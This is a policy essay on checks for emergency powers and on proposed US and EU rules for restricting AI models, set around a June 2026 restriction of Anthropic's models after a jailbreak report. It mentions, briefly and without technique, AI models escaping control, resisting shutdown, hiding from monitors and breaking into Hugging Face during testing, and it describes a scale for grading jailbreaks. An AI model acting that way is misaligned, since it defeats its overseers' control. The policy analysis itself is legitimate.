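Congress can normally take a power away from a president only if the president agrees or two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. With a sunset clause, the power instead ends unless Congress renews it. Lauenroth points out that half of the House, or forty senators using the filibuster, can block a renewal. Congress can also attach new limits to the renewal, and the president must accept them or lose the whole power.

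Section 215 of the Patriot Act shows how much the effect of a sunset clause depends on what legislators know. Congress renewed the section unchanged while the phone-records programme run under it was secret, but reformed it at the 2015 deadline, after Snowden's leak. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* argues that without the deadline, the dispute would have continued and the programme might have survived.

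Section 215 expired in March 2020 while the House and Senate disagreed over renewing it again. Three months earlier, the Justice Department's inspector general had found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser. The applications relied on a different power, but the findings gave some Republicans a reason to join civil libertarians in opposing the renewal. The renewal effort collapsed in May, when Trump threatened a veto. The FBI could still use section 215 in investigations that had begun before it expired.

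*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) found that sunset clauses had not led Congress to seriously reconsider its counterterrorism laws. Berman argued that supporters of the clauses overestimated how much conditions would change by the expiry date and underestimated the president's influence. She also saw a drawback in the clauses themselves, because worried legislators vote for a harsh law when they expect to correct it later. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports that critics call this a "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad laws to pass.

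Berman wrote before the two best counterexamples, which came in 2015 and 2020. Australia's experience is also mixed. AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide whether Parliament renewed the intelligence agency's power to question and detain people, whatever the official review found. Parliament renewed the power several times. In 2020 it abolished the detention power, which the agency had never used, but expanded the questioning power to cover espionage and foreign interference. De Vries and Molloy, in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws*, conclude that sunset clauses may restore accountability, but only with a high-quality, evidence-based review, which fits the history of section 215 well.

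### Emergencies that presidents renew themselves

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 was meant to end permanent emergencies. A Senate committee had found four outdated ones still in effect, including the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933, according to Little's article for the History channel. Under the Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end one sooner by a vote of both houses, without the president's signature.

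The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't make law without giving the president a chance to veto it, which removed the main check on the president's emergency powers but left the powers in place. Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency against the president's wishes. It voted twice to end the emergency that Trump declared in 2019 to pay for a border wall, and he vetoed both measures. The Act also doesn't define an emergency, as Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center explained in an interview carried by the local radio station KTTZ (2025).

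About 47 of the 91 national emergencies that presidents had declared since 1976 were still in force in late June 2026, going by the dates in the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. The oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* had put the number in force at 48. In August Trump declared another, to keep foreign equipment out of the power grid, according to Kommersant's *Спецрежимный президент*.

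Congress has ended only one emergency in the Brennan Center's table, the one over Covid-19, in April 2023. President Biden signed that resolution, and he had already planned to end the emergency in May. Trump renewed the emergency over the 2001 attacks again this September. A companion emergency is the basis for a sanctions framework. Julie Myers Wood, a Treasury official under George W. Bush, wrote that nobody had decided to make that framework permanent, but "it became permanent anyway" (quoted in Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

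A yearly deadline does little when the person who holds the power also decides whether to renew it. Some reformers want emergencies to end within weeks unless Congress approves them, and Somin (2026) also urges Congress to act in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*. But when senators proposed such a limit in 2019, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most declarations, though presidents might declare fewer emergencies or end them sooner (Federation of American Scientists, 2019).

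Expiry dates can also fail because officials can use another legal power instead. The old export-control statute expired several times, and each time the president declared an emergency and used economic powers to keep the same regulations in force. The Brennan Center's table lists six such declarations between 1983 and 2001. The last one supported the regulations until Congress passed a new export statute in 2018, and presidents have kept renewing that declaration since. The 2018 law, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, has no expiry date.

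### When there is no time

The strongest objection to these safeguards is that disclosure and delay can do harm. City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* recalls Alexander Hamilton's argument that a single executive can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", which a legislature can't. Even Goitein (2025), a leading critic of emergency powers, accepts in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that Congress can't always respond quickly enough. If a model could disable hospitals, a month of public comment would be far too long, and a published explanation might show attackers how to do it.

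One safeguard is a private hearing in which a lawyer with a security clearance can challenge the government's secret evidence. Since 2015 the secret US surveillance court has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances to argue against the government. Britain has used cleared "special advocates" in immigration and terrorism cases since the late 1990s. Once they have seen the secret evidence, they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain why it is wrong. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this is unfair when the case rests mainly on secret evidence and the person knows too little about the allegations to answer them. An AI developer would have the same problem if officials showed an advocate a jailbreak and told the developer nothing.

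Another safeguard lets officials act before getting a court's approval, but only for a short time. The attorney general can start an emergency wiretap on a suspected spy without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days. If the court refuses, the government generally can't use what it heard. This barely slows officials down. How much it protects people depends on the court, which rejected only about a dozen of more than 30,000 applications in its first three decades.

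A short order can also lapse as intended. Trump took control of Washington's police in August 2025 under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. He threatened to declare a national emergency to keep control, although Goitein points out that none of the 137 powers available in a national emergency covers the city's police. Congress did not extend the order, and it expired in September. The wider operation continued, with National Guard troops staying in the city under other powers. A rule against reissuing the same order on the same facts would make such deadlines harder to avoid.

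### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

| Safeguard | Step it interrupts | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | A claim becomes an official finding | Useful, but only for what testers may examine |
| Separating testers from punishers | A company or person decides whether to report a danger | Strong in aviation, little tried in AI |
| Written reasons and published criteria | A finding becomes an order | Good when a court can read them |
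| Public comment | A draft becomes a binding rule | Good against bad drafting, no help against a private letter |
| *Freedman* deadlines | An order stays in force while officials delay | Good for films and seized goods, untested for AI |
| Judicial review | An order survives a challenge | Good when judges see the evidence and needn't presume it is right |
| Purpose limits | Officials put a power to a new use | Mixed, and better with penalties and few exceptions |
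| Inspectors general | Misuse stays hidden | Good at finding it, but presidents can dismiss them |
| Expiry unless the legislature renews | A power outlasts its reason | Effective after a scandal, otherwise often routine |
| Expiry unless the president renews | A power outlasts its reason | Poor |

The best-supported safeguards put evidence before someone who can refuse the power and doesn't answer to the official who wants it. They include inspectors with access to files, judges who read the secret evidence, and sunset clauses that follow a serious review. The evidence for them, like the evidence of reuse, comes mostly from well-known episodes, so it can't show how often the safeguards fail unnoticed.

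Closed hearings with cleared experts and emergency orders that lapse within days are plausible safeguards for AI, but they have little track record in that field. A mistaken order does less harm if it expires sooner, which is a reason to try short-lived orders before the evidence is complete. Purpose limits alone deserve the least confidence, because the officials they restrain are usually the first to interpret them.

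## What rules have been proposed for AI, and how would they have handled June 2026?

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it published no reasons, set no end date and gave the company no hearing. Members of Congress, think tanks and Anthropic have since proposed rules that would fill some of these gaps, and the European Union already had its own law. The proposals and the EU law differ mainly in who can act first and how soon someone else can overrule that action.

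### A review agency with deadlines

Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency and, separately, to give it a narrow emergency power. Without that power, officials would turn to export law even if the agency existed. The agency is needed so that someone checks the emergency orders.

Under this plan, the agency would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, mostly in parallel with the developer's own testing. Outside evaluators would validate the results, and the agency would write down its findings. If a credible report of acute danger arrived later, the agency could start a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order. It would need to get the claim independently validated and issue a written determination within 30 days. If it missed a deadline, the order would lapse.

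Rasser argues that 72 hours could be enough, even though developers probe their own models for months, because reviewers would only be checking one specific claim against results they already had from the earlier review. That is plausible for a report like Amazon's, which described tasks that other people could repeat, but less plausible for a suspicion about who has obtained a model, which no technical test can settle.

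The agency would also have a range of remedies. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while one that gave attackers moderate help could lead to narrower access and more logging. A dangerous capability with safeguards that people could bypass would bring temporary restrictions. Only an acute threat to national security would trigger an emergency order and a classified review. In June, though, Anthropic and the administration disagreed about which of these cases applied, so graded remedies would have helped only if someone other than the two sides had decided.

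The main drawback is the 30-day wait. Rasser argues that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown, and that approval could help to sell American models abroad. The comparison is with FedRAMP, a programme that lets US agencies reuse one security approval for a cloud service, but cloud companies complained for years that its approvals were slow and expensive. The review might not have caught Amazon's technique, since officials had already tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. In June, the review would have been useful mainly for the test results it left behind.

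### An emergency power for Commerce

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Most of it concerns routine duties such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but Section 8 adds an emergency power.

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that isn't publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime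 without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing that the danger was too urgent. The bill sets no minimum notice, so officials could argue that the 90 minutes' notice Anthropic says it received would have been enough. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last 90 days and need a published factual basis, with redactions. Each renewal would need a new finding.

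The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days. The secretary would have to hand over all the information behind the order, show that adequate evidence supported it, and decide within 30 days. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. These requirements improve on the June letter, which by Anthropic's account gave no details, and on the letter that ended the controls, which gave no criteria for reimposing them.

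The secretary must prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for making one, so a secretary could avoid the duty by publishing none. This loophole is probably accidental, but it would reward the secrecy that officials imposed on CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, last summer.

The bill also limits court challenges to provisional orders. Until a final order exists, a court could hear only a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. This is harsher than the law officials used in June. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, went to court 11 days after the letter and argued that Commerce had exceeded its statute. Under section 8, a judge would apparently have had to refuse to hear that argument, and an 18-day shutdown could have ended before any court could examine it.

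### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to be able to cut off users or shut down a model. The homeland security secretary, acting through the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, could order them to do so after a "covered incident".

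The bill defines four kinds of covered incident: a model interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides something from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. All four involve a model misbehaving rather than a person misusing it, and the definition excludes structured testing. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5, and it did what they asked, so their report would almost certainly not have qualified. The bill also doesn't stop Commerce from using export law instead, so events in June could have unfolded the same way.

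The bill might not cover the Hugging Face break-in that inspired it, because the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

Orders under this bill would have no expiry date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Under the Supreme Court's *Freedman* rule for film censorship, by contrast, a censor's failure to act counts against the censor. The company could, however, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow.

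Moran has also introduced a narrower AI Incident Reporting Act. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to Commerce, which would then have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). The bill would not create a power to stop a model, but had it been law in June 2026, Congress might have learned of a danger from someone other than the officials acting on it.

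### After the November elections

Neither main bill has passed either chamber. Both will die when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless leaders find time for them in the last weeks. If the bills die, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a friendlier House and Senate. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 majority in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules for frontier models but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

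On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. He wants the kill switch bill passed before January, but it is still in the Homeland Security Committee.

The FRONTIER Act is still being revised. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, including risk disclosure and audits. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stronger state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The emergency power described above comes from the July version.

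### Conditions on any restriction, and doubts about licensing

The Center for American Progress accepts that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, but it wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Its most useful idea is that these limits should apply "regardless of the authority used", which would cover export controls as well as any new power. It offers conditions more than a complete design, and doesn't say how long a restriction could last or which court would hear a challenge.

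The override would be weaker than it sounds because the president could veto it. A restriction that expired unless Congress approved it would avoid this problem.

Dean Ball, who criticised de facto licensing in a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, had suggested an alternative in his 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The FRONTIER Act borrows some of this structure by having licensed private organisations assess the largest developers, but it would make participation compulsory and protect the assessors from lawsuits instead.

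At the other end, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced in 2025 would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Ball's approach would avoid that kind of requirement, and a private certifier could have asked Anthropic for a fix in June without involving the cabinet. His plan would give officials no new powers, but it would leave their existing ones in place, so Commerce could still have sent its letter. People who oppose licensing would probably also need a statute that says whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

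### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises them through its AI Office. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about a month after the American controls ended. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations.

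Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's technical documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.

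Under Article 93 the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic and Commerce reached a similar agreement on 30 June, but only after the models had gone offline.

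A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These articles contain no fast emergency procedure, which could delay action against a real danger but can also help prevent unjustified restrictions. They also set no maximum length for a restriction. The Commission could act only on the European market, so it could not have switched a model off worldwide.

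### Grading a jailbreak

All of these designs leave somebody to decide how bad a particular bypass is. Anthropic published a draft scale for this in July, after Fable 5 returned. It has five levels, from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score comes from four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
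- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the four scores together set a minimum level. A judge can raise that level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

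If Anthropic's own tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored zero on the first axis, because weaker models on sale could do the same work. The administration would presumably have disputed that score, because it worried about what the gap might lead to, while the scale mostly measures what a technique has already unlocked. The judge could still raise the level to account for that risk, but the rules don't specify who the judge is.

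The obvious objection is that a developer should not write the scale that measures its own failures. On the first axis, a developer's earlier releases can make its next jailbreak look harmless, because the comparison can include them, as Anthropic's did in June. Anthropic is drafting the scale with its Project Glasswing partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, and companies that sell similar models have the same interest in low scores. The discoverability axis is also odd for a regulator, because a technique scores lower while a trusted reporter keeps it secret.

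In the scale's defence, the rule against lowering a score works against the developer, someone had to write a first draft, and Anthropic has asked for outside criticism. Software security offers a reasonable way to fix the ownership problem. Companies grade ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained since 2005. They often score their own products but don't control the formula. A similar body could take over the jailbreak scale and decide which models count as the baseline.

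### The June facts under three designs

The table applies three of the designs to what officials knew on 12 June 2026. It assumes each was already law and ignores the start date of the European powers. The likely remedies are inferences, while the other rows follow the text of the proposals or the law.

| | What happened | Rasser's agency | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely remedy | Licence required for all foreigners, so Anthropic switched both models off | A patch and monitoring, or narrower access if reviewers feared a wider bypass | Probably no final order on Amazon's report alone, though a provisional one was possible | A request for information, then talks about a fix |
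| Time limit | None | 72 hours for the review, then 30 days for a written determination | 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders | None for a restriction |
| Who checks the claim | Commerce, by a process it has not made public | Agency staff, then an independent evaluator | The commerce secretary, after consulting an under secretary | The AI Office, with outside experts if it wants them |
| Where the company can appeal | Federal court, on narrow grounds | The courts, which Rasser doesn't specify | A Commerce hearing, then federal court in Washington after a final order | The EU's courts |

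The proposed time limits would not necessarily have shortened the June shutdown. A 72-hour review starting on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive spoke to the Treasury secretary, would have ended on 14 June. Fable 5 would have stayed on sale until then, at some risk if officials were right. A temporary order could then have lasted until mid-July. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order served on 12 June could have run until 27 July, or about a week less if Anthropic had asked for a hearing at once. Both periods are longer than the actual 18-day shutdown. The rules would probably have changed the order's scope and the evidence officials had to produce more than its length.

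Anthropic's best argument was that GPT-5.5 could write the same test code, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk would have made that argument harder to use. The bill excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". Some of the flaws Amazon's researchers used were already public and would fit this exclusion, but test code from GPT-5.5 would not. Anthropic could still argue that the bill's clause on weapons requires help that "is not publicly available", and that a model on open sale is publicly available. A court might accept this, though the exclusion suggests that availability from another model does not count.

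### Would a statute restrain officials or equip them?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through section 8. This clause is the best argument that a statute would restrain the executive. An order issued on that ground under another law would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue immediately.

Whether the clause applies depends on the reason officials give. In June, Commerce cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology, and it could do so again without claiming that 50 deaths were imminent. Officials would then face fewer limits when claiming a modest danger than a grave one. The government could also still exclude suppliers from its own contracts, since the Pentagon justified its designation of Anthropic by the risk to its own systems. The Center for American Progress proposes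 attaching the limits to any restriction, under whatever law, which would close much of this gap.

The argument that a statute would entrench executive power starts from the June letter's weak legal position, since no court has ruled on whether the letter was lawful. An express power to suspend models would settle that question in the government's favor, and developers could no longer rely on the major questions doctrine. Some supporters want this, including Lieu, who calls in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* for the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Section 8 would also let the secretary renew an order indefinitely by making new findings, and deadlines that the executive can extend itself have a poor record.

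People who expect courts to defer to security claims should therefore prefer a statute, since it would at least require reasons and a hearing, while those who expect courts to reject an order like June's have more to lose from one. The strongest reason to legislate is that developers already comply with informal requests that no judge has reviewed. This favours a statute in general, but not the bar on reviewing provisional orders, because officials could still act immediately if a court could review the order after a week.

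### Can CAISI be independent?

Rasser would build the new agency on CAISI, but agrees with its critics that the centre is too exposed to politics today. The commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. It has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million in total since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million a year. Rasser proposes a statute that would give its leaders fixed, staggered terms, protect its funding, require written findings and set a date by which Congress must reauthorise it.

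Funding is an easier problem than protecting officials from dismissal. Fixed terms protect an official only if the president respects them, and Trump's dismissals of inspectors general are a reason to doubt that protection.

The FRONTIER Act provides less independence. An earlier draft had CAISI run the system of private assessors, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary appointed by the commerce secretary. The commerce secretary must consult the under secretary before restricting a model but doesn't need their agreement.

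The private assessors would be partly independent of the secretary, but developers would pay them and the under secretary would license them. They could lose their licences if a model they had verified turned out to be unsafe, though not if they had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. They would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. An anxious assessor would probably report too much, which is safer than reporting too little but would give officials more occasions to act.

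The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially but drops an earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill. An engineer could report that an assessor had missed a problem or that a secretary had exaggerated one, but might be fired for it.

A duty to publish may matter more than who employs the evaluators. If CAISI had been required to publish an unclassified finding in June, the secretary could still have overruled it, but the disagreement would have been public.

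### Can a release rule reach open-weight models?

Review before release matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall weights once they have been downloaded. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary stop a developer from publishing weights, and an order would normally also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had downloaded the weights before the order could keep using them.

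The kill switch bill would cover even less. It applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it probably wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights. A large cloud company that ran the model for customers might be covered. The EU's law covers open-weight models with systemic risk, and on paper they can be recalled under it.

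Foreign developers are the larger problem. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and an American agency can't delay their release. It could press American cloud companies not to host them, but a capable attacker could run them elsewhere. A strict rule would therefore mostly restrict American developers of open-weight models. Rasser hopes that allies will recognise each other's reviews, but the list of possible partners doesn't include China.

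A release rule could still delay the most dangerous open-weight models for the six months or so that Chinese developers probably need to catch up. Defenders would gain most from that delay if the rule also let them use the models.
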